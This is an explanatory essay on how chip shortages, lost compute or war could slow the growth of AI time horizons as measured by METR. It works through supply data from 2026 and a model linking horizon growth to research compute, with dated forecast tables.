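# How compute shortages and war could delay reasoning models and change forecasts of when they appear

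## What the forecasts measure and what the claim says

Forecasts of artificial intelligence estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work, such as a software project that takes a skilled person a month. Forecasters often choose a measure of ability, plot it for the leading models of the past few years, and extend the line. This assumes that whatever caused past progress will continue, and one possible cause is a growing supply of chips. The leading models are now reasoning models, and companies need very large numbers of specialised chips to build and run them. If a shortage or a war interrupts the supply, the forecast dates may change, but so might other things, such as which models people can afford to use.

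### Reasoning models and compute

A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Developers first pre-train it on an enormous collection of text, which gives it broad knowledge, and then adjust it in post-training so that its answers are useful to people. A reasoning model is a language model that has also gone through reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning, and that writes out long chains of steps before it answers.

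Reinforcement learning here means that the developer sets problems whose answers a computer can check, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the patterns behind the correct attempts more likely. An early 2025 primer from the research group Epoch AI drew on the Chinese company DeepSeek's unusually open account of its model R1. DeepSeek rewarded R1 only for correct final answers, not for good steps along the way, but the model still learned to write long chains of reasoning, and longer chains gave better answers. With older models such as the original GPT-4, asking for more steps had soon stopped helping.

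All of this takes compute, or computing power, which people measure in arithmetic operations or in the chips that perform them. Training compute is the number of operations used to make a model, and the developer uses it once. Inference compute is used each time someone runs the finished model, and it grows with the length of the chain of thought. The attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning look like inference, but they count as training compute because the model is not finished. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other to some extent. A small model trained on more data can match a larger model trained on less, and the small one takes less compute per use.

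Research compute is the compute developers use to produce the next model, including both training and experiments. Compute for serving customers is counted separately, though developers may well use the same chips for both.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure behind these forecasts is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person seconds. One of the long ones, making a financial testing tool run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

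They then paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Each task's length was the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks with no usable time, researchers estimated the length. The models attempted each task about eight times, and researchers scored each attempt as a success or failure against a threshold representing human performance.

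Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the last step is to fit a curve to that fall. For a model with horizon $h$ and a task of length $t$, the probability of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops off. When $t$ equals $h$ the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. Other success rates come off the same curve. An 80% chance needs $t = h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$, which for $\beta = 1$ is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. With only two numbers to describe the whole curve, though, the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note that a model can get better at very long tasks and see its 80% horizon go down.

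A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for capable people who are new to the work. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

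The current figures come from METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model of March 2025. It also estimates that the best model's horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were too limited to measure the best models, and by May 2026 it was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

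Many older forecasts assume that models' time horizons double every seven months. Kwa and colleagues estimated this rate from models released between 2019 and early 2025, beginning with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds. Their exact estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, but it is now out of date. After enlarging its task suite in January, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Growth had sped up at about the time the first reasoning models came out. Part of the change came from the larger task suite, since the old one had given 165 days for the period since 2023. Because a doubling time depends on the tasks and years used to measure it, two published figures can differ by a fifth or more without any disagreement about the models.

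The 27-hour figure also applies to work that a computer can mark. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement too, and on those METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed 46% of the research tasks that the company estimated would take a human two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon on such work at perhaps two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI estimated its task lengths while METR timed many of its own, but it is a reason not to apply the 27-hour figure to work in general.

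### From a trend to a date

Turning the trend into a forecast takes one line of arithmetic. Pick a target horizon $H^*$, count the doublings between it and today's horizon $H$, and multiply by the doubling time $D$:

$$\text{wait} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H^*}{H}\right)$$

Kwa and colleagues set a target of one working month, or 167 hours, and extrapolated from early 2025 to estimate that it would be reached between mid-2028 and mid-2031. That target is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, reaching it would take nine and a half months, until about September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would be reached in about June 2028.

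If today's horizon is wrong by some factor, the forecast date shifts by a fixed number of months, however distant the target. If the doubling time is wrong, the error in the date grows with every doubling needed to reach the target. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. In the calculation above, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about four months, while a 10% error in the doubling time shifts it by about one. For near targets, then, today's horizon is the less certain input.

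That holds only while growth stays exponential, and past data cannot settle whether it will. METR prefers an exponential because it fit much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve in March 2025, and because growth has not visibly slowed. But *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of the enlarged task suite, found that four reasonable curves fit about equally well and diverge strongly in the future.

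*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast from early 2026 that started from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. At a little under two doublings a year, the horizon would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, METR put the next model, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and the forecast looked too low. The November figure of 27 hours was close to the forecast's median, although it was measured on different tasks.

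### Three dates

In such a forecast, "September 2027" could mean the month when a laboratory first has a model with a one-month horizon, the month when the public can use it, or the month when using it is worth the money. The trend is based on public dates, because Kwa and colleagues plotted each model against the day its developer first announced it.

Laboratories have new capabilities before they release them. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from that report, which Anthropic finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than any model the public had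 seen. When the assessment came out on 5 November, the July model had existed for more than three months, which is close to one doubling at the current rate. Someone who tracked only releases would have placed Anthropic about one doubling behind where it was.

A model can be released before some firms can afford to use it. A time horizon doesn't measure price, because METR runs each agent up to a limit on text and time and records whether it succeeded. According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up 62% from September, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. An outside firm that paid list prices for the median amount would spend about $50,000 per researcher in a month of 21 working days. Some firms would find that cheap. Whether others could afford a public model would depend on its hourly cost,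 which is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a skilled human would need.

### The claim in four premises

The September 2027 forecast is conditional on no event lengthening the doubling time. The claim about shortages and war concerns what happens if such an event occurs, and it has four premises.

1. Capability rises with compute. With the methods of the day, a developer that has more research compute gets models with longer time horizons.
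2. A shortage or a war cuts compute. It may do so as a shock, a sudden outside event such as an export ban, or it may bring on a slowdown, a lasting fall in the rate at which compute grows.
3. So doublings and releases come later. The same horizons arrive in the same sequence, at later dates.
4. What a model costs to run depends on its design and not on its date, so the cost order stays the same.

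The conclusion that doublings would come later depends on both earlier premises and on an unstated one, that nothing else makes up for the missing compute. The argument doesn't establish how long the delay would be, so that has to be calculated from the formula above. With 2.6 doublings to go, each month that a shortage adds to the doubling time adds 2.6 months to the wait. If the doubling time rose from 3.6 months to five, the forecast would move from September 2027 to late December.

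The premise about costs is separate from the delay, and someone could accept either one and reject the other. "Cost order" means the ranking of successive models by what they cost to run on a given kind of task at a given date. "Design" includes the size of the model and the length of the chains it writes. Suppose a developer plans to release three models in March, July and November, and running them on the same one-day coding task will cost $20, $60 and $200. A customer who will pay at most $100 can use only the first two. A shortage then pushes the releases back to June, December and the following May. If the premise is right, the third model is still the most expensive, and still the first one this customer would have to pass on. The prices themselves might have risen or fallen, because the premise concerns only their ranking.

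## Three ways to run short of compute

A shortage or a war can leave a laboratory with less compute for research in three ways. With slow arrivals, new chips come later because factories or building sites fall behind. With lost chips, the laboratory loses chips it already uses through damage, a cancelled lease or a ban on access. With diversion, it keeps every chip but moves some from training to serving customers. The three differ in how much compute they take from research and how long laboratories need to recover.

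Diversion is easy to overlook because it can happen while the supply of chips grows on schedule. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers. Over a year its compute grows 2.5-fold, to 250 units, while its customers' needs grow fourfold, to 160. That leaves 90 units for research, which is 50% more than before but 40% less than the 150 units the old split would have provided.

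### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is all the chips in operation at a given moment, and the flow is what manufacturers add in a quarter or a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute in chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the flow grows at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, because most of the stock is recent. Growth of 2.5-fold a year looks about right for the stock too, since a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold in a year.

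Set the stock at the start of a year to 1. On trend it ends the year at 2.5, so the usual additions are 1.5. If only a fraction $f$ of them arrives, the stock ends the year at this share of its trend level:

$$\frac{1 + 1.5f}{2.5}$$

With no new chips, $f$ is zero and the stock ends at 40% of trend, a year behind. With half the usual additions, it ends at 70% of trend, nearly five months behind.

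After a year with no chips, the recovery depends on the factories. If deliveries return immediately to their old trend line, the gap closes quickly because each year's additions are much larger than the last. The stock would be back to 76% of trend one year after deliveries resumed and 90% a year later. If the factories also lost a year of growth, the stock would stay at 40% of trend and reach every later level a year late. If growth instead slowed permanently from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the stock would be at 80% of trend after one year and 51% after three, and the gap would keep widening.

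Losing existing chips does less lasting harm than losing a year of deliveries. If a tenth of the stock disappeared on 1 January and deliveries continued, the total would be 10% below trend that day and 4% below by December. If the whole stock disappeared, the total would still reach 60% of trend by the end of the year, compared with 40% after a year without deliveries. For the first few months, though, there would be almost no chips to run a model on.

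Most of a laboratory's compute can have arrived within the past year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit of compute.) According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so its chips stay in the fleet for several years. Even so, without the chips that arrived during 2025, OpenAI would have ended the year with less than a quarter of the compute it had.

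The worked example leaves out chip failures and installation time. If a tenth of the old chips failed or went out of use during the year without deliveries, the stock would end at 36% of trend. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI puts the number in operation at roughly 16 million if installation takes one quarter and 12 million if it takes two. A halt in sales would therefore affect data centres three to six months later. The growth rate matters less. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate the example's two results would be 33% and 67%.

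A more serious omission is that newer chips are better at some work than one would expect from their raw compute. Epoch AI found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Without that year's chips, capacity for agents would have ended the year at about 22% of trend. A laboratory whose customers mostly run agents would then be under strong pressure to use research chips to serve them, so slow arrivals can cause diversion.

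### The squeeze of 2026

In early 2026, customers adopted AI agents faster than companies could find chips to run them. An hour on a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, its most advanced at the time, cost $2.75 in February and $4.08 in April, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Rents for the older H100 also rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that they were up 40%, and by October a one-year H100 contract cost 60% more than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. The cloud company CoreWeave began asking smaller customers to commit for three years instead of one, and SemiAnalysis knew of providers that wanted full payment upfront for one-year rentals.

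Rents show that demand for compute outran supply, but not that supply fell. The stock of compute was growing at about its usual pace, so although new chips came later than customers wanted, they did not fall behind the trend that forecasts rely on. Rents also don't show whether the buyers who couldn't get compute wanted it to train models or to run them.

The clearest evidence concerns service to customers. Hindustan Times reported that traffic through the interface businesses use to reach OpenAI's models rose from 6 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March. That is 2.5-fold growth in under six months, and compute takes a year to grow that much. Anthropic's equivalent interface worked 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which means it failed for about 23 hours. Software companies commonly promise 99.99%, which would allow 13 minutes. Anthropic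 also limited use during weekday peak hours, and The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* lists new limits or metered prices at the coding tools GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Windsurf. These examples show worse service. If anything, they suggest that laboratories resisted moving chips from research to customers, because a company willing to move them all would have had less need to ration.

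OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator, partly to move compute from Sora's users to customers of coding and business products built on a new model. The app went offline on 26 April. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, also said the company was not pursuing some projects for lack of compute. Some of those projects may have been research, so her remark is weak evidence of slower training.

The strongest evidence that research ran short of compute comes from Google. In 2024 it paid $2.7 billion to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer, who later told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards. Hindustan Times also reports that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research. Moving chips between research projects slows one model and speeds up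 another, so the Shazeer episode alone doesn't establish that Google's research shrank. But about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, so its researchers compete for compute with paying customers as well as with one another.

Slow arrivals of compute hurt small companies directly. The startup Arcee had secured money and compute from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre fell behind schedule. In 2025 a startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 chips for a two-month training run and could not find a suitable contract. The shortage blocked training in that case, although 120 chips are a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory uses.

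Few laboratories lost chips in the squeeze. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports a new rule requiring cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Existing leases continue, so Chinese laboratories keep the chips they rent but get new ones more slowly. Short leases create a risk of sudden loss. For example, Anthropic rents a great deal of compute from SpaceX, which owns the rival laboratory xAI, and Elon Musk has said that either side can end the agreements.

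Some rents fell in November. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips dropped 10% that month, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. At a trading event described in NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, 59% of those present wanted to sell chip contracts and 23% wanted to buy. SpaceX cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. These rates are not directly comparable with April's $4.08, because they come from a different seller and may cover different terms. By early December some developers were renting out servers they did not need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

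This surplus may do little for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips with fast links between them. Musk said that rents were still rising for such blocks but falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so Musk has an interest in calling them scarce. A surplus of small clusters can still help training indirectly by taking over the work of serving customers, which is the reverse of diversion. Musk, for example, was trying to rent GB300 chips to run Grok, xAI's model, so that the unrented part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre could concentrate on training.

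There is good evidence that the leading laboratories have been short of compute for serving users, but little evidence that they have been short of compute for research. METR's 3.6-month doubling time, published in November, gives no sign that the shortage slowed them, although they may have secured compute for some of the models it covers before the shortage began.

### Limits on supply in peacetime

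Growth in compute could slow without any outside event, as it has before. The flow of new chips grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. But the total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which makes them with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

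Construction time is one limit on compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest AI sites take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, so a company that decides today to build one is unlikely to be able to use it before late 2028. SemiAnalysis judged that a lack of data-centre space was the main constraint in 2025, but that chip production had become the main constraint by early 2026.

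In chip production, the shortages are in memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which passes data to the processor much faster than ordinary memory does. Both are types of DRAM and compete for the same factory capacity, and three companies make about 90% of the world's DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a Samsung executive's estimate that HBM could rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. That shift alone would yield about 1.5 times as much HBM. For compute to grow 2.5-fold, the remaining factor of about 1.7 would have to come from higher total production or from chips that do more arithmetic with the same memory. Micron, one of the three companies, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. The shortage already affects Nvidia, whose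 server builders have told large customers to expect higher prices, according to Fortune (2026).

It is harder to tell whether power will run short. The head of the cloud company Vultr said in April that buyers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. Yet Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so compute can grow faster than power even when power is limited. OpenAI tripled its power in both 2024 and 2025 and got about four times the compute each year. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12, OpenAI already expects its power growth to slow from threefold to 2.5-fold a year.

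Sources disagree about whether a lack of finance limits compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues that money is unlikely to be the limit in the near term. It cites the nearly $50 billion that lenders put up for a project Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google and Broadcom have promised to cover losses on most of that debt if the payments stop. Lenders charged 8.5% instead of 5.75% on debt that had no such promise and would be repaid last. The Information, introducing a panel of cloud-company executives in May, named capital as the main bottleneck. Both can be right, because a leading laboratory with a rich guarantor borrows on better terms than a cloud company does. The interest bill of CoreWeave, a cloud company, reached $846 million in the third quarter, according to Fakti.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI охлади свръхочакванията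 на производителите на чипове*.

Finance also looks less secure further out. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Five of the largest buyers were on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. If spending stopped growing, the compute added each year would still grow 1.3-fold, because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. In the worked example, the past year's additions were 0.6, so next year's would be 0.78 instead of 1.5. The stock would end the year at 71% of trend, about the same as if half the expected chips were lost. After a second year of flat spending it would be at 45%, close to the result of a full year without deliveries.

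### Whether high demand pays for more compute

A shortage caused by high demand might correct itself, because customers pay for more service and the laboratory spends the money on chips, some of which can go to research. This seems largely true of Anthropic, though relief took months. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while its service was failing. Its spending on compute reportedly doubled in the following quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, and in May it agreed to rent all of xAI's older data centre, Colossus 1, and part of Colossus 2. By late November it was reportedly declining to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200 chips.

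However, Epoch AI estimates that the price of renting compute rose about 30% across the industry in early 2026. If Anthropic had paid that increase on all its compute, doubling its spending would have bought only about 1.5 times as much. The extra customers also used some of the compute their payments funded. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that laboratories often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be, so a sudden rush of customers initially takes chips from other uses.

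The chips Anthropic rented also already existed and moved from one laboratory to another. In December, Musk was looking for chips to run Grok. SpaceX was also looking for new customers to rent its older chips, so it had partly chosen to sell compute it could have used. But in the short run, revenue mostly moves chips between buyers, and new production takes longer to respond. This may barely affect a forecast based on the best model in the world, because the laboratory that gains chips may be the one that makes that model, but it would affect a forecast for all laboratories together.

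That source of growth is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly 15–20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% in five years. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as in the worked example, this would take three years. After that, their compute could grow no faster than total production. To keep it growing fourfold, spending would have to more than double every year from around $1 trillion, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

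The objection also assumes that growing customer demand caused the shortage. If a factory stops production or a country blocks exports, the shortage brings no new customers, so laboratories must pay the higher rents from existing revenue unless they can raise their own prices.

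## How slower compute growth lengthens the doubling time

A laboratory that ends a year with 70% of the compute it expected will probably build its next model later, but how much later depends on how time horizons respond to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives a rule in which the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of research compute. Under this rule, if compute doubles once a year instead of twice, growing twofold rather than fourfold, time horizons take twice as long to double.

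### Deriving the rule

The rule is based on two trends. Between 2019 and 2025, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months, and research compute also grew at a steady exponential rate. Whitfill and colleagues checked the second trend for OpenAI by estimating its spending on training and experiments from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. They then converted the dollars into arithmetic operations, which required some guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how busy they were and what they cost. On a logarithmic plot, both trends are roughly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

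The theory itself starts from two equations. In the first, the time horizon $H$ depends on effective compute:

$$H = F(AC)$$

$C$ is training compute and $A$ is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. If better methods double $A$, a training run has the effect of one twice its size. $F$ can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how the algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}$$

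$E$ is the compute spent on experiments, and $\lambda$ determines how much that compute helps. When $\lambda = 1$, doubling experimental compute doubles the rate of improvement. The exponent $b$, also positive, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as the algorithms improve. Economists use the same equation to describe how research produces ideas, usually with researchers as the input. Whitfill and colleagues use only compute as the input because they think it may be the main bottleneck.

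Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the algorithms' growth rate is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{b}$. If experimental compute outpaces the difficulty of new ideas, this ratio rises and the algorithms improve faster, which makes the next ideas harder and pulls the ratio back down. It settles where the top and bottom grow equally fast. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, that happens when

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{b}\, g_E$$

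Algorithms improve at a steady rate only while experimental compute keeps growing. If compute stayed constant, algorithms would keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Next comes the horizon. Let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Effective compute grows at the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms, so

$$g_H = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

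Finally, suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute $R$. Then $C$, $E$ and $R$ all grow at the same rate, and

$$g_H = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{b}\right) g_R$$

This rule holds if $\gamma$ is constant. The two steady trends imply that it has been, because if $g_H$ and $g_R$ both stayed the same for years and $\lambda/b$ is fixed, $\gamma$ must have stayed the same too. A constant $\gamma$ means that the horizon follows a power law, proportional to $(AC)^{\gamma}$.

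Whitfill and colleagues put $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and take $\lambda/b$ to be about 0.95, from an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The factor in front of $g_R$ is then about 0.89, so the horizon doubles a little less than once each time research compute doubles. That fits the two nearly parallel lines in the OpenAI data.

The steady trends alone can't show that compute causes longer horizons, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have a constant ratio of growth rates, whether or not one drives the other. The causal claim comes from the two starting equations, so the rule is only as reliable as they are. The equations also rule out a software-only singularity, a runaway in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without needing more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their forecasts only for the period before any such runaway begins.

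### The test on Llama and Qwen

Part of the theory can be tested without relying on trends over time. Among models built with the same algorithms, $A$ is fixed, so the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The slope should also be the same for model families with different algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each in several sizes. They inferred most horizons from scores on other benchmarks. For Llama they also ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to the resulting 30 data points and let each pairing of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after allowing for those levels (the shared-slope $R^2$).

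The points level off somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because of how Meta trained Llama. Meta used the same text to train the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so the biggest model had relatively little data for its size and probably wasted some of its compute. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used a published formula to estimate how well each model had learned its training text, then calculated the least compute that could have achieved the same result. With this adjusted compute, the $R^2$ rose to 0.949.

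A slope of 0.454 means that ten times the training compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. The fit holds reasonably well over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't call it decisive, because it uses only two families and the levelling off may be real. They also point out that other theories with a constant $\gamma$ would fit equally well. The test covers only the first equation, so it doesn't measure how experimental compute affects algorithms, which accounts for nearly half of the growth in their numbers.

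Neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 is a reasoning model, so the slope mostly reflects pre-training compute. Labs can also use compute for reinforcement learning, where the returns may be different.

Once $\gamma$ is known, one can rearrange the equation for $g_H$ to find how fast algorithms have improved. Whitfill and colleagues get about 3.5-fold a year, which matches an earlier independent estimate. But their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so the agreement is weak support.

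### The forecast from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizon growth by dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth, then multiplying by the compute growth they expect. They based expected compute growth on OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after that, and that chips would keep getting cheaper per operation as quickly as they had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

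With slower compute growth, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. A one-week horizon at 50% is delayed by only two.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after 2028, when each doubling takes longer. A milestone reached before 2028 isn't delayed. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% has the same effect as choosing a longer task, because a model's 80% time horizon is several times shorter than its 50% horizon.

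The published delays are rounded to whole years but are precise enough to estimate the slowdown. On the old trend, a one-month horizon (167 hours) would follow a one-week horizon (40 hours) by about 14 months. Delaying the one-month horizon by four years and the one-week horizon by two lengthens that gap to about 38 months, so the doubling time in the slow period is roughly a year and a half instead of seven months. If an 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than a 50% one, it lags by two to 2.6 doublings. Because each doubling takes longer, this lag adds two to two and a half years to the four-year delay, for a total of six to six and a half years, close to the published seven.

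These dates are already outdated because they assume the seven-month doubling trend. At the current pace, the one-month horizon would arrive before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The horizon would be around 350 hours, or two working months, by the start of 2028, and only longer tasks would be delayed. A slowdown expected on a fixed date therefore delays a given milestone less if progress is faster beforehand.

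### Diminishing returns, researchers and protected training runs

The levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data could mean compute has diminishing returns. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by letting $\gamma$ change as training compute grows. In the best fit, $\gamma$ fell and $R^2$ rose to 0.972, though an extra parameter would always improve the fit a little. They then assumed training takes a tenth of research compute and chose $\lambda/b$ so that the new curve matched OpenAI's history. This version delays the one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

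If returns to compute diminish, each doubling of the horizon needs a larger multiple of effective compute than the last. With $\gamma$ at 0.454, a doubling takes about 4.6 times the effective compute, and if $\gamma$ fell to 0.3, it would take ten times. Slow compute growth causes a longer delay when each doubling needs more compute, so Whitfill and colleagues treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns diminish. It is an upper bound if returns increase.

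The modelled delay is a little shorter if progress on algorithms depends on staff as well as experimental compute, because the number of staff keeps growing when compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues give staff a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute 0.33, and assume that OpenAI's workforce grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

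The size of the cut depends on how fast compute was growing before the slowdown. The formula gives 43% if compute had been growing fourfold a year and 40% if it had been growing 2.5-fold, because steady staff growth accounts for a larger share of progress when compute contributes less. If research compute stopped growing, staff growth alone would sustain about 14% of the horizon growth seen with fourfold compute growth. These figures assume that the research staff are people. If AI agents do much of the research, the supply of labour could grow faster than 1.6-fold, but it would also depend on compute. If hiring slows along with compute, as it might when both depend on the same investors, the cut returns to the original 50%.

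The rule also assumes that training and experiments keep fixed shares of research compute, but a laboratory under pressure could change them. Whitfill and colleagues show that this makes no difference if the shares are already right. With $\lambda/b$ at 0.95, training would need about half of research compute for the shares to be right. But their version with diminishing returns puts training's share at a tenth, which would leave a laboratory a lot of room to protect its training runs.

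Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of research compute, with 10 for training and 90 for experiments. Compute usually grows fourfold a year but now only doubles, to 200. If the laboratory still lets training grow fourfold, to 40, it has 160 units left for experiments, compared with 180 if it split the shortfall evenly. Horizon growth then falls by less than 30% in the first year, rather than by half. By the third year, however, training would take 640 of 800 units, experiments would shrink, and horizon growth would be lower than with an even split. A laboratory could therefore use this approach to get through a shortage of a year or so.

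### A pause and a slowdown

According to the rule, the best horizon falls as many months behind its trend as research compute does. In a pause, compute stops growing for a while and then resumes its old growth rate. This shifts the whole curve to the right by the length of the pause, so one-week and one-year tasks are delayed equally. In a slowdown, compute keeps growing at a lower rate and falls further behind every month, so the delay grows with every doubling.

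For a slowdown, let $n$ be the number of doublings still to go, $D$ the old doubling time and $r$ the new growth rate of compute as a fraction of the old one. The delay is

$$\text{delay} = nD\left(\frac{1}{r} - 1\right)$$

When compute growth halves, $r$ is one half and the delay equals the original wait. Going from 27 hours to a month of work takes 2.6 doublings. The wait for those doublings grows from 9.5 months to 19, which moves the forecast from September 2027 to about June 2028.

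The table compares a halving of compute growth with a one-year pause, if either began now. The waits are in months.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait on trend | Wait after a one-year pause | Wait if compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 0.6 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| One month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 19 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 34 | 45 |

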